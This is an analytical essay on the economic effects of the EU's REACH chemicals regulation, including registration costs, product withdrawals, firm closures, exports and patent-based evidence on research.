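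The most recent figure is hard to compare with earlier ones because it may count either substances or registrations. CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, a consultancy's summary of ECHA's June 2026 report, gives an average of 361 "new substance registrations" a year for 2021 to 2025, of which EU manufacturers filed 45%. If each of these is a separate substance, launches have nearly doubled since the first decade of REACH. But a substance can have more than one registration. In 2017 ECHA counted 4,217 registrations for its 1,640 new substances, or about 450 registrations a year. If the 361 are registrations in that sense, the number has dropped by a fifth.

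Nobody has a comparable count for chemicals below one tonne, where REACH removed the duty altogether, so registration statistics would not show a surge in small-volume launches after 2008. The other indicators are mixed. Notifications for the research exemption held steady at 5 to 20 new substances a month from 2008 to 2016, while firms' inquiries to ECHA before registering new substances gradually increased.

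### Was it the design of the rule?

There is fairly good evidence that requiring test data does not stop firms from launching new chemicals. Notifications in the EU rose from about a dozen a year to about 300 while the base set of tests remained compulsory, and the authorities tightened the testing requirements in 1992. The same reform made a notification in one member state valid in all of them, which may have helped. The wider duties under REACH did not make the EU unusually expensive either. A 2016 study for the Commission put the cost of launching a new chemical there in the middle of a range that included the United States, Japan, China, South Korea and Canada.

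The claim that the exemption for old chemicals was what held back new ones has less support, though it fits the German case studies and the economics. If the exemption had been a major obstacle, launches above one tonne should have risen noticeably once it ended. On the most straightforward reading of the counts, they stayed about level until 2017. Defenders of the claim can reply that REACH had not really ended the exemption by then. Firms had until May 2018 to register most old chemicals in small volumes, and in the meantime they were busy registering the rest. By June 2018 they had registered 21,551 chemicals, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH over 21000 substances registered*. On this view, launches should rise after 2018, and the figure of 361 would be the first sign of that, provided that it counts substances.

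The financial crisis also began around the time REACH took effect, so a count alone could miss a gain from the new design that the recession cancelled out, or a loss that the relief for small volumes offset.

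## What did registration cost, and did products or firms leave the market?

Under REACH, anyone selling an existing chemical had to pay for a registration dossier or stop selling it. Counts of new chemicals don't include products withdrawn this way. How many sellers withdrew products depends partly on what the dossiers cost, and the most detailed cost figures come from the second of the three registration deadlines.

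### The bill for 2013

By the end of May 2013, firms had to register the existing substances they made or imported at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. Consultants for the European Commission estimated that this round cost about 459 million euros for 2,998 substances, or about 153,000 euros each. Of that, firms spent just under 249 million on preparing dossiers and dealing with other registrants, 109 million on safety data sheets, and just under 102 million on tests and data.

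The consultants calculated the total from average costs in their online survey. Firms had spent an average of 66,300 euros on each substance in this tonnage band, excluding ECHA's fees. An average of 2.31 firms registered each substance, which gives about 153,000 euros per substance. Only 86 of the 566 firms surveyed gave enough detail for this calculation, and the consultants warned that the error could be large. The total may be too high, because some of the firms registering a substance did so in smaller quantities and probably paid less than the average. Adding fees, which averaged about 10,600 euros per firm and substance, would raise the total to roughly 530 million euros.

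The average is a poor guide to what any one firm paid. From the telephone and online surveys, the consultants could calculate the cost per substance for 200 firms. It ranged from 543 euros to 666,667 euros, and half of the firms paid less than 43,500. A firm pays little if it joins a finished dossier with dozens of other registrants, but it pays for everything if it registers alone. About half of the substances registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes had only one registrant. The median firm spent 200,000 euros on all its substances in the 2013 round, though one firm reported spending 100 million.

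This is a small sum for the industry as a whole. Total EU chemical sales were 519 billion euros in 2015, according to the *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018), the European Commission's official review of the law. The 2013 round cost less than 0.1% of that, and most of the spending was a one-off. If registration did serious damage, it was because the cost fell unevenly.

Registration is only part of the cost of complying with REACH. The consultants described other costs that few firms record separately, such as the time managers spend learning the law, checks on suppliers, and trials of new formulations on customers' machines. One global company appointed someone in each of its major subsidiaries to manage the replacement of substances of very high concern across more than 40,000 products. When the Commission asked the public which EU laws were most burdensome for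 small firms, REACH received the most responses, over 50% more than the runner-up, the rules on VAT refunds. As of 2015, nobody had estimated the full cost of the law.

### Cheaper tests, dearer paperwork

The Commission published a forecast in 2003, before the law was passed. The consultants updated it to 2015 prices and compared it with what firms reported.

| Per substance at 100 to 1,000 tonnes | Forecast | Estimate for 2013 |
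|---|---|---|
| Dossiers and coordination | €38,500 | €82,900 |
| Safety data sheets | €19,800 | €36,400 |
| Tests and data | €135,000 | €33,900 |
| Total | €193,400 | €153,200 |

The forecast of total cost was fairly close, but only because two large errors partly cancelled out. The forecasters left out the legal and administrative work of filing jointly, because the plans for data-sharing forums came later. But they also expected firms to spend four times as much on tests as the firms actually did.

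Firms may have spent little on tests because they had more old data than anyone expected, which would be a real saving, or because they left gaps in their dossiers, which would only delay the spending. The consultants found evidence only for the second explanation. A German screening of dossiers for the highest-volume chemicals found that most had deficiencies. Advisers who had worked on registrations also told the consultants that data for the higher tonnage bands often cost very little, because firms had used substitutes for testing or had so far submitted only proposals for tests. Firms can sell a chemical while ECHA considers such a proposal, so part of the testing cost would come after 2013. The 459 million is therefore probably less than the law will eventually require these firms to spend.

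The consultants then estimated the cost of the 2018 deadline, which covered chemicals sold at 1 to 100 tonnes, by simulating a very large number of substances. The model used plausible probabilities to randomly assign each substance a set of existing data, some hazards and a number of registrants, then calculated the cost of registering it.

For chemicals at 1 to 10 tonnes, registration cost a total of 228 million euros, less than the 295 million forecast before the law, mainly because of the relief lawmakers added after the forecast for low-volume chemicals with no sign of particular danger. For chemicals at 10 to 100 tonnes, the total was 1,136 million, almost twice the forecast of 581 million. Registering one substance cost about 13,400 euros in the lower band and 252,600 in the higher one.

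The large figure for the higher band depends on two animal studies, a screening test for reproductive harm and a 28-day study. The earlier forecast put the price of the screening test at about 24,000 euros in 2015 prices, while more recent estimates were around 97,000. It also assumed that firms could skip both studies for 58% of substances by predicting the results from the chemical's structure. The consultants pointed out that the law still requires the screening test when a firm predicts no reproductive harm. They assumed that firms could make no such substitutions, so their total is a worst case. ECHA expected predictions to replace more of the environmental tests than in earlier rounds.

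Firms registered far fewer substances than the simulation assumed. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) reports that 5,435 companies submitted 33,363 dossiers by the deadline. After its checks, ECHA had granted 32,515 registrations for 10,708 substances, of which 7,462 were new to the register. The consultants had started from 25,000 unregistered substances and assumed that firms would withdraw about 3,500, leaving roughly 21,500. The 7,462 new substances were about a third of that number.

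At the simulation's prices and mix of the two tonnage bands, registering 7,462 substances would have cost about 470 million euros instead of almost 1.4 billion. This is a rough guess, because a substance in the higher band costs 19 times as much to register as one in the lower, and ECHA's statistics do not separate the two.

### Why small firms paid more per tonne

A firm that joins a shared dossier usually pays its share of the cost by buying a "letter of access", which gives it the right to rely on the data. The law requires a fair price but lets the registrants decide how to calculate it.

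The consultants modelled a group of five firms with a dossier that costs 200,000 euros, of which 110,000 is administration, such as running the forum and contacting customers about how they use the chemical. The table shows two ways to divide the 110,000 euros, either equally among the firms or by tonnage band, with each band counting ten times as much as the one below it.

| Firm's yearly volume | Equal shares | Cost per kilogram | Shares by tonnage band | Cost per kilogram |
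|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tonnes | €22,000 | €0.01 | €52,100 | €0.03 |
| 1,000 tonnes | €22,000 | €0.02 | €52,100 | €0.05 |
| 200 tonnes | €22,000 | €0.11 | €5,200 | €0.03 |
| 20 tonnes | €22,000 | €1.10 | €520 | €0.03 |
| 2 tonnes | €22,000 | €11.00 | €52 | €0.03 |

With equal shares, the smallest firm pays 1,000 times as much per kilogram as the largest. If its chemical sells for 10 euros a kilogram, the administrative charge alone exceeds a year's revenue from the product. Many groups used equal shares for administration in 2010 and 2013. The consultants judged fairness by the cost per kilogram and concluded that some of the conditions set in 2010 were unfair and discriminatory. Equal shares have some justification, because emailing a firm that sells 2 tonnes takes as much work as emailing one that sells 2,000, and 52 euros would hardly cover it. But much of the administration, such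 as finding out how hundreds of customers use the chemical, grows with the size of the business.

Another common term also favoured large firms. Under the standard agreement from Cefic, the industry's European association, a corporate group paid for only one letter of access, even if several of its subsidiaries had to register. In one case the consultants looked at, 22 registrants belonged to only 11 groups. If 22 such registrants split a cost of 110,000 euros equally, each would pay 5,000 euros. Under the Cefic rule, each group would pay 10,000 euros, so a small firm with no subsidiaries would pay twice as much as under an equal split.

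The other was a surcharge for late registration, often 10% of the original price for each year of delay. A letter that cost 30,000 euros in 2010 would then cost 54,000 in 2018. Inflation in those years never exceeded 3.1%, though early registrants argued, correctly, that they had tied up their money for the benefit of those who came later. Many groups kept charging the surcharge after ECHA's Board of Appeal found the practice discriminatory. It particularly affected small-volume sellers, because the law had given them the latest deadline. More than 3,000 of the substances in the 2018 round were already on the register, so firms registering them that year joined existing dossiers.

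Since January 2016, a regulation has required registrants to itemise the cost of each study and keep it separate from administrative costs. This came too late for the first two registration rounds, but firms could rely on it in 2018.

The European Commission's 2018 review also reports that small and medium-sized firms paid 5 to 25% more per substance than large ones, but the survey figures behind this claim are weak. The 25% comes from the lowest tonnage band, where the average was 40,300 euros for smaller firms and 32,800 for large ones, but only 5 smaller firms and 14 large ones answered. The medians were nearly identical, at 20,000 and 19,300 euros. At 100 to 1,000 tonnes, the band with the most answers, smaller firms paid less, an average of 63,700 euros against 88,600. Small firms seem to pay about the same for a dossier as large ones and to spread the cost over fewer tonnes.

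### Products that disappeared

The main evidence on product withdrawals comes from the same 2015 study. Interviewers telephoned 1,076 firms in 15 member states, 62% of them small or medium-sized. Another 566 firms, some of them outside the EU, answered the online questionnaire, and the consultants interviewed 56 firms in depth. All of these data are self-reported, and the consultants did not try to estimate what would have happened without REACH.

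In the online survey, 31% of the 281 firms that answered the question said the 2013 requirements had led to the withdrawal of a substance they used or sold. The 2018 review puts the share of downstream users whose suppliers had withdrawn a substance at 16%. The share was 32% among formulators, the firms that mix chemicals into products such as paints, but 8% among suppliers of articles and 5% among end users.

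These are shares of firms, which can be much higher than the share of chemicals that disappeared. If each firm used 200 chemicals and one chemical in 500 disappeared, about a third of firms would lose at least one. The gap between formulators and end users fits this, because a paint maker buys far more substances than a firm that uses the paint. A firm could also answer yes if one supplier dropped a chemical that others still sold.

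In the telephone survey, 54% of firms that lost a chemical switched to another product from the same supplier and 52% changed supplier (some did both). In about a quarter of cases, the firm stopped making a particular mixture or article. Switching supplier was relatively easy in 2013, when many of the chemicals concerned had several suppliers. The consultants expected it to be harder in 2018, because fewer firms make each low-volume chemical.

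The withdrawn chemicals were mainly specialities that firms produced in small tonnages and at low margins, as one would expect when registration has a fixed cost. The loss in sales was therefore smaller than the number of withdrawals suggests. But a chemical can matter more to its buyer than to its seller. One small firm told the consultants that it had stopped supplying a chemical that only one customer bought. The product had earned little, but the customer depended on it for an ageing technology, and the firm did not know what had happened to that customer.

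In a follow-up, the consultants contacted 83 firms and received 31 replies, many from firms with no withdrawals to report. Among the rest, a tiny importer had lost about five substances and a fifth of its turnover, and a large manufacturer had dropped about 30 products, including several specialities. Another large firm had dropped several products because of their hazards, but said it would probably have cancelled them anyway. Chemical companies regularly drop old products, and the consultants could not tell how many of the reported withdrawals were routine.

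Lawmakers had hoped for some of these withdrawals. One large manufacturer reported that a business unit had dropped products with 4.9 million euros of turnover because their hazards made them not worth registering. A survey of competitiveness would count these as lost products, even though their withdrawal would be a success in a survey of safety.

ECHA's counts are a better guide to how many chemicals disappeared. Before the 2013 deadline, firms told the agency they intended to register 3,103 substances. They did not register 933 of these, but they registered 828 others that nobody had announced, so the total of 2,998 was only 3% below the plan. Some of the 933 were not lost, because firms had cut their volumes to below 100 tonnes and could register in 2018.

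The 2018 round is harder to interpret. Firms newly registered 7,462 substances, compared with an expected 25,000, but this gap is not clear evidence of mass withdrawal. The 25,000 figure comes from estimates made before the law took effect, when nobody had a reliable count of low-volume chemicals. Many of these chemicals may never have sold more than a tonne a year per firm, and sales of others may have dropped below a tonne as registration approached. Inspections have also since found many imported chemicals on sale without the required registration.

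A few firms did plan deep cuts. One large manufacturer intended to withdraw 32 of its 78 remaining substances and move some of them to sister companies outside the EU. A medium-sized firm expected to lose 60 of its 150 dyes, though it said it could do without them. Both cuts were about 40%, much higher than the 10 to 15% that the consultants assumed in their simulation. But even if every firm had cut that deeply, 15,000 of the estimated 25,000 substances would have remained, twice as many as ECHA received. The original estimate was probably far too high, so it can't be used to measure how many products REACH removed.

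### Firms that closed, sold up or moved

In interviews, the European Commission's consultants heard of otherwise healthy businesses, built up over decades, that had closed or sold themselves to larger competitors because of the cost of REACH, but they did not count how many. A survey is a poor way to find such firms, because a company that closed in 2011 could not answer a questionnaire about the 2013 deadline. However, the consultants noted that small firms in serious difficulty may have been the most likely to reply to their follow-up.

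Some of the firms that did reply expected to be in danger by 2018. A small manufacturer estimated that registering its last 20 to 30 substances would cost 1 to 3 million euros, far more than its profits. An importer with a turnover below 3 million euros had about 80 chemicals it considered essential and another 40 near the one-tonne threshold. It said it could not afford letters of access for even a tenth of them.

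ECHA counted 1,352 small and medium-sized companies among the 5,314 that completed registrations in 2018, including 296 of what the EU calls micro firms, with fewer than about ten employees. Micro firms filed an average of two registrations each, compared with about seven for large companies. So hundreds of very small firms stayed in the market, but these figures don't count the firms that had left or the chemicals that the remaining firms had dropped.

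A firm can also stop registering without going out of business. One large company told the consultants that it had stopped importing several chemicals and now bought them from EU suppliers that had registered them. This reduced its margin slightly and made it dependent on those suppliers. Importers seem to have given up chemicals more readily than manufacturers, which own plants designed to make a particular product. These withdrawals leave fewer sellers of each chemical even if no firm closes.

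Some smaller firms gained from this. In the telephone survey, most firms saw no effect on their position against competitors from outside the EU. Among the 252 that answered a question about how their position had changed, 47% of small and medium-sized firms reported a stronger position and 46% a weaker one. Among large firms, 32% reported a stronger position and 66% a weaker one. One possible reason for the gains is that foreign suppliers left the market rather than pay for registration, and their customers turned to EU suppliers.

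There is some evidence of relocation, but it mostly concerns the lists of hazardous chemicals. According to the 2018 review, about 4% of suppliers of products containing substances of very high concern had moved production out of the EU, and about 9% had stopped using the substance commercially. The closest question in the 2015 study was how firms had responded when a listed substance was withdrawn. Of the 243 firms asked, 6% had moved operations out of the EU and 12% had ended the activities that relied on the substance. Almost half of the 243 had never experienced such a withdrawal. Among the rest, the shares were about 12% and 23%, or roughly 15 and 30 firms.

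These figures are weak evidence about the effect of having to file a dossier, because the firms were responding to a listing. A firm can also end an activity without closing. According to the 2018 review, some of the lost business probably returned through substitutes or new products.

A firm that sells in the EU gains little by moving abroad to escape registration, because the duty also applies to imported chemicals. Moving makes sense for a firm that sells its chemicals outside the EU, or that can import a finished article instead of a chemical. Consistent with this, the only downstream users who told the consultants they were considering a move were those making mixtures for markets outside the EU. About 7% of firms named moving production abroad as a response to losing a chemical.

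Official statistics can also show firm closures, and they include companies that would never answer a survey. *The Effect of the EU Carcinogens, Mutagens or Reprotoxic Substances Directive* (2026), from the EU's Joint Research Centre, uses them to look for closures under a different law, which limits workers' exposure to 41 hazardous agents. Amendments in 2017 and 2019 affected different industries at different times, so the paper could use difference-in-differences to compare highly exposed industries with others that the limits had not yet reached or never would.

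Economists using Eurostat data for 2005 to 2020 found no statistically significant change in the number of enterprises, productivity or profitability. Firms in the affected industries bought more materials, invested more and employed more people, but mostly in the first two years. The economists concluded that firms had absorbed the cost through temporary adjustments.

This is mildly reassuring about chemical safety rules in general, but it is limited evidence about REACH. The directive is about workplaces, so a firm complies by changing its ventilation or equipment, and a small firm may need less of both. By contrast, a REACH dossier costs about the same however little the firm sells. The study also covers whole industries, such as chemical manufacturing, where the closure of a few dozen small firms could easily go unnoticed, especially if new ones opened. Its data end a year after the second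 amendment. The economists caution that their results depend on fairly strong assumptions that the industries would otherwise have moved in parallel.

### Exports and closed plants

If registration had made European chemicals much more expensive, exports should have fallen. The 2018 review cites a 2016 modelling study which estimated that registration costs had reduced EU chemical exports by about 0.01% compared with what they would have been without REACH. That is less than 52 million euros a year, which is 0.01% of all EU chemical sales at home and abroad. The reviewers considered the model too limited for a firm conclusion, mainly because it is hard to estimate what would have happened without REACH. But the result is plausible because registration costs are small relative to the industry's sales, and most firms in the telephone survey said they had absorbed the costs rather than raise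 prices.

The argument has returned in recent years as companies have closed chemical plants in Europe. Industry representatives blame regulation, among other things. Others point to expensive energy and growing production in Asia.

Besides the price of a dossier, the industry points to weaker competitiveness and uncertainty about future rules. In the 2015 telephone survey, nearly three quarters of the manufacturers that saw an effect on their competitiveness against firms outside the EU said it was negative. Companies also told the consultants that investors considering a new production line cannot be sure the authorities will still allow the chemicals it uses in 30 years. A competitor abroad can use a chemical that needs authorisation in the EU and then sell the finished article in the EU. Each closure has several causes, and a small additional cost can be enough to close a plant that was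 already barely profitable.

The decline started before REACH, which is the first problem with this case. The European Commission's 2018 review cites a report by the consultancy Oxford Economics, commissioned by Cefic itself, which found that by 2012 the EU's share of the world export market had been falling for 20 years. REACH was in force for only about the last five of those years. China accounted for 40% of world chemical sales by 2015, and its market was growing faster than the global average.

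Energy is a bigger cost for the chemical industry than for any other manufacturing sector. The industry used 12% of the energy consumed in the EU, and it also needs oil and gas as raw materials. The reviewers concluded that energy and raw materials put European producers at a disadvantage against the United States and the Middle East, while wages, capital and other fixed costs mattered most against China. They thought the slowdown in exports might come from petrochemicals, the basic materials made from oil and gas.

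Registration costs also matter least for petrochemicals. The survey's average cost for the highest tonnage band is 81,000 euros, so a plant that makes 500,000 tonnes a year pays 16 cents per tonne of a single year's output, which is too little to make its owner close it.

The argument is much stronger for plants that make many chemicals in small amounts. A site producing 50 dyes at 20 tonnes each would need 3.5 million euros for dossiers, at that band's average of about 70,000 euros each. That is 3,500 euros per tonne of a year's output. Speciality chemicals still provided 58% of the EU's trade surplus in chemicals in 2015, so the sector was not close to collapse after the first two registration rounds, though most of its small-volume products had not yet reached their registration deadline.

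Timing is also evidence against registration as the cause of the recent closures. Firms had paid for most of their dossiers by May 2018 and cannot recover the money by closing, so those costs give them no reason to shut a plant years later. Future costs could, such as those from further tests that ECHA demands or the possible listing of an important chemical. The price of gas, which rose sharply in Europe in 2021 and 2022, could also lead firms to close plants.

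## Did registration reduce chemical research?

Registration also took money and staff time that firms staying in the market might otherwise have spent on research. Two economists have used patent records to look for a fall in research, and the European Commission's consultants asked firms about it directly. Neither found a large one, but the evidence is limited and mostly predates the 2018 deadline.

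### Patents before and after the law

Ghisetti and Quatraro compared the number of patents that firms applied for before and after REACH took effect. They used ECHA's public register to identify firms that had registered substances for use in food by October 2014. They then matched these firms to company accounts in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Belgium, and to applications at the European Patent Office from 1990 to 2011. The final sample had 288 firms.

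The study focuses on chemicals in food because they can reach almost everyone. But many of the substances on its list, such as sulphuric acid, ammonia, urea and titanium dioxide, are bulk chemicals with plenty of other uses. The companies that make them tend to be large and diversified, and the study counts all of a firm's patents, not just those related to food.

Ghisetti and Quatraro compared each firm's average patent applications in 2004–2007 with its average in 2008–2011. They also compared 2005–2008 with 2009–2011, because the first duties applied only from June 2008. They counted all patents, chemical patents, and patents classed as "green" under three official classifications of environmental technology. The table gives each comparison's p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed. Researchers often take a value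 below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

| Type of patent | 2004–07 against 2008–11 | Same, trend removed | 2005–08 against 2009–11 | Same, trend removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Chemical | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Green (WIPO list) | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Green (OECD list) | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Green (ECLA list) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

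Firms applied for fewer patents after REACH than before it, and the fall in chemical patents is borderline significant. But European chemical patenting had peaked in 2000 and had been declining for years before the law. A firm that filed 100 patents in 2004 and two fewer each year after that, for reasons unrelated to REACH, would average 97 a year in 2004–2007 and 89 in 2008–2011. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a loss of eight a year. Once Ghisetti and Quatraro removed the trend, none of the differences was close to significant.

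They had hypothesized that REACH would lead these firms to innovate more, but concluded that it had not. They also found no significant decrease in innovation, so their results don't support the claim that REACH cut research.

### How much the result can bear

A high p-value means the data show no clear change, but there may still have been one. Ghisetti and Quatraro report p-values but not the size of the changes, so a reader cannot tell whether the data rule out a 20% fall in patents, or even a larger one.

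Removing the trend can also hide a real effect. Suppose the law cuts a firm's patents from 100 a year until 2007 to 92 a year from 2008. A straight line fitted to 2004–2011 falls by about 1.5 patents a year, which accounts for six of the eight lost patents and leaves only two to attribute to the law. A line fitted to 1990–2011 would hide only about one of the eight. Ghisetti and Quatraro do not say which years they used.

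The patent counts look too high. The 288 firms have 895,123 applications, or more than 3,100 each. A recent release of the OECD's patent database holds 4.7 million applications worldwide since 1977, as Tomić and Dragičević report in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (2026). It seems unlikely that 288 firms from five countries filed almost a fifth as many in 22 years, so the 288-firm dataset may count some applications several times. If so, the results give extra weight to those patents.

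In the leading chemical countries, applications to the European Patent Office fell after 2007, while applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty rose. The treaty lets a firm seek protection in many countries at once, and Ghisetti and Quatraro suggest that firms were increasingly protecting their inventions outside the EU. Their test of individual firms uses only European Patent Office applications, so part of the fall could be a change in where firms file.

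The sample also leaves out the firms that REACH was most likely to hurt. It includes only firms that had registered at least one substance by 2014, so it excludes companies that closed or gave up chemicals because of the cost. Many small-volume producers are probably missing too, because they had until 2018 to register. The patent data end in 2011, so they cover only the first of the three registration deadlines.

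### No group to compare with

Ghisetti and Quatraro could only compare the same firms before and after REACH, because the law covers every European firm that makes or imports enough of a chemical, whatever its size or industry. Economists who study the EU's carbon market, by contrast, can compare firms that the scheme covers with similar firms that it doesn't.

The biggest other change in those years was the recession that began in 2008, when many companies cut their research budgets. It falls almost exactly in the "after" period, so the unadjusted figures probably exaggerate any harm from REACH. Removing a long-run trend does not correct for this, because a recession is a sudden drop. Since the drop in patents was no bigger than the trend predicted, perhaps neither the recession nor the law had much effect on these firms, or perhaps the recession reduced their patents while the law increased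 them.

Ghisetti and Quatraro considered whether other EU laws, such as those on cosmetics and on hazardous substances in electronics, could explain the results. They dismissed these laws because their sample concerns food. This is not very convincing, since a company that registered citric acid for food might also make ingredients for shampoo, and its shampoo patents would be in the data.

Firms also knew about REACH years before it took effect in 2007. KPMG (2005), a consultancy, had already studied its likely effects on business and innovation for an industry consortium. Firms may have cut research before 2007, which would make the comparison understate any harm, or rushed to patent substitutes, which would make it overstate the harm.

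Early responses of this kind are plausible. Tomić and Dragičević studied patents around three more recent EU laws and policies, including the data protection regulation (GDPR). They found that patenting responded to EU policy signals in the years before adoption, rather than to the date a law came into force. If chemical firms behaved the same way, neither 2007 nor 2008 is the right year to divide the data.

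Ghisetti and Quatraro suggested instead that firms did not respond because the long deadlines encouraged them to wait and see. This explanation is consistent with the law having little effect on research before 2011, but if it is right, a test ending in 2011 is weak evidence of the whole law's effect.

### Did firms do more research or less?

In the European Commission's 2015 study, 26% of firms in the telephone survey reported more research because of REACH, compared with 8% in the online survey. The consultants suggested that the online respondents knew REACH better, but said the reason for the difference was unclear.

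The wording of the telephone survey may partly explain the difference. It asked how REACH had "encouraged innovation and created new business opportunities", which invites a positive answer. The two figures may also measure different things, since the consultants describe the telephone result as more research activity and the online result as a bigger research budget. A firm can start a new project without spending more overall if it drops another.

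Among firms interviewed by telephone, 44% of formulators reported more research, compared with 30% of manufacturers and 11% of distributors. Formulators mostly buy substances that their suppliers have registered, so their extra research probably had more to do with replacing ingredients than with preparing dossiers.

In the telephone survey, half of the downstream users that had lost a substance said they had done research to find an alternative, and 24% said they had changed their manufacturing processes to avoid needing it. In the online survey, the figures were 62% and just over a third. A paint maker that spends a year finding a replacement thickener has done more research, but its customers may get the same paint as before.

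In both surveys, about a fifth of firms said they had launched new products or services because of what they learned while complying. The consultants then asked 83 respondents about such opportunities. Of the 28 that replied, six could describe one that had materialised. Two of these opportunities came from having the same rules across the EU rather than from research. The others included new replacements for the hazardous flame retardant HBCDD and a by-product that a firm had developed for sale under the research exemption.

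### Researchers who moved to compliance work

In the online survey, 53% of firms had not moved any resources from research to registration. About a third had, and for most of these the move was temporary. The 75 firms that answered a question about the share of research staff they had moved gave these answers:

| Share of research staff moved | Firms |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 36% |
| 11 to 25% | 28% |
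| 26 to 50% | 23% |
| 51 to 75% | 3% |
| 76 to 100% | 1% |
| Don't know | 9% |

Firms that moved staff moved about a fifth of their researchers on average, using the midpoint of each range. If a third of all firms did this, the average across all firms would be 6 or 7% of research staff at the time of registration, or 2 or 3% counting only permanent moves. This is a rough estimate from a small group, and it gives every firm equal weight regardless of how many researchers it has.

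A loss of 6% for a year or two would be noticeable but not dramatic, and it should have shrunk once firms submitted their dossiers. The consultants found that firms diverted a slightly smaller share of their research resources for the 2013 deadline than for the 2010 one. Most firms also had other staff to do much of the work. In the telephone survey, 58% gave REACH tasks to their health, safety and environment team, and more than half had the equivalent of one or two full-time employees working on REACH.

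In very small firms, one person may handle both research and compliance, and may also own the company. A few months of work on a dossier could stop such a firm's research altogether. A survey question about the share of research staff moved to other departments would miss this, because the owner has not moved.

### Time to market

Just over half of the firms that answered the telephone question about launch times saw no change. About a third reported a delay, including 9% whose products took over a year longer to reach the market. Only 1% said they now launched faster, and the rest did not know. If the delays of over a year averaged 18 months, the average delay across all firms that gave an answer would be a little over three months.

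These figures cover only 196 of the 1,076 firms in the telephone survey. The consultants named suppliers of articles, formulators and distributors as the most affected, and 41% to 50% of each group reported a delay. But these groups contained 8, 20 and 12 firms respectively, so the 50% of article suppliers was four companies. The result for manufacturers is more reliable because 109 of them answered. About a third reported a delay and 60% saw no change.

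The question covered "REACH and the various procedures involved", so a firm might have included time spent dealing with a listed substance, and the delays cannot all be attributed to registration. A firm that sells only existing chemicals might have answered "no change" because it had launched nothing that needed a new dossier.

### Why the answers may be slanted

Firms were more negative when the consultants asked about their ability to compete with companies outside the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2018), an annex to its review of REACH, 35% thought the law had harmed their capacity to innovate and 11% thought it had helped. More than half reported neither effect. This is consistent with 26% saying they were doing more research, because a firm can spend more on replacing old ingredients and have less time to invent new products.

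Firms probably overstated the harm. The Commission had paid for the study and could propose changes to the law, so companies that wanted lighter rules had an incentive to complain. The surveys also covered 2010 to 2013, when the European economy was weak, and managers might well have blamed REACH for part of a research cut that would have happened anyway.

Firms may also have understated the harm. Those that closed could not reply, and many downstream users did not yet know what the law required of them, so they had little reason to report an effect. The person who answers a survey about REACH is often the compliance manager, who would know how many hours a dossier took but not which projects the head of research had decided not to propose because a niche chemical would never recover its registration cost. Theory predicts that these unproposed projects are the main loss, but company records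 do not show them.

The share of firms reporting a change in research is also a poor guide to the change in total research. Suppose nine small firms each raise their research spending by 50,000 euros and one large firm cuts its spending by 2 million. In a survey of these firms, 90% would report an increase, although total spending had fallen by 1.55 million euros.

The surveys are more useful for showing how REACH affected research than for measuring the total effect. They show that some chemists moved to compliance work, some products reached the market later, and firms did extra research to replace chemicals that were no longer available.

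### Who used the research exemption

Companies sent ECHA 1,468 notifications under REACH's research exemption between 2008 and 2014. Large firms accounted for 82% of them, medium-sized firms for 14%, and small and micro firms for about 2% each. Germany accounted for 39%.

The exemption does not appear to have been too complicated for small firms. According to the Commission's 2018 review, small and medium-sized firms submitted around 16% of notifications, which is similar to their share of registrations. Many small firms would never need the exemption because their trial batches weigh less than a tonne. But nearly a third of the companies in the Commission's panel of small and medium-sized firms had not heard of it. About half found it useful.

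The number of notifications is also some evidence of how much research firms did. If registration had discouraged them from developing new chemicals, fewer substances should have reached the pilot stage, where the exemption applies. Use of the exemption increased between 2008 and 2014, but notifications for new substances stayed about level. The growth therefore probably came from work on existing chemicals, which fits the reports of firms looking for replacements. Some of it may just reflect firms learning about the exemption or using it to delay paying for a dossier. The exemption also does not cover research in small quantities, so the notifications miss the stage where most ideas begin and fail.

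### A better test

In its tender for the *Study on the Impacts of the REACH 2018 registration deadline* (2020), the European Commission asked for an assessment of how the costs had affected competitiveness, innovation and the structure of the industry. A March 2020 letter about the study invited companies to take part in a consultation. Asking firms again would bring in the small-volume producers that the earlier studies missed, but firms' answers could be slanted for the same reasons as before.

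Newer statistical studies focus on hazardous substances that the authorities have singled out. Biggi (2024), in *Steering responsible innovation*, uses patents up to 2016 to study listed chemicals, and Mollo studies firms affected by the limits on PFOA. Neither study measures the effect of the general duty to file data.

One option would be synthetic control, the method Tomić and Dragičević used. Researchers build a stand-in for the EU from a weighted average of other countries, choosing the weights so that the average matches the EU's patenting before the law, and then compare the two afterwards. For REACH, this would be better than a simple before-and-after test, because a worldwide recession would affect both the EU and the stand-in. But American and Japanese firms that export to Europe also bear the costs of REACH, and South Korea and China later passed laws partly modelled on it, so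 the comparison countries would have experienced some of the same effects.

The most promising approach compares firms that had different registration deadlines under REACH. Suppose two firms in the same line of business each sell 20 existing chemicals. Firm A sells 300 tonnes of each a year and had to register them all by 2013, at a cost of about 1.4 million euros if it paid the survey average. Firm B sells 50 tonnes of each a year and had until 2018. If A's yearly research spending fell from 5 million euros in 2010 to 4.4 million in 2013, while B's fell from 5 million to 4.8 million, the estimated effect of registration is (4.4 − 5) − (4.8 − 5) = −0.4 million euros a year.

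The 2018 deadline provides a second test. If registration caused the gap, B's research should fall relative to A's as B pays for its own dossiers. A's research should also recover if the effect was temporary. A gap that kept growing would suggest some other difference between the firms, such as weaker demand for A's products.

Researchers would have to group firms by their sales before the law, since some firms cut their volumes to reach a lower band. They would also need research spending from official statistics, including for firms that later closed. The biggest obstacle is that companies usually keep their sales volumes for each chemical confidential. Even with perfect data, the method measures only the difference between the two groups. If firm B began saving for 2018 as early as 2012, or if both firms abandoned new niche products because of the future cost, the estimate would be too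 small.

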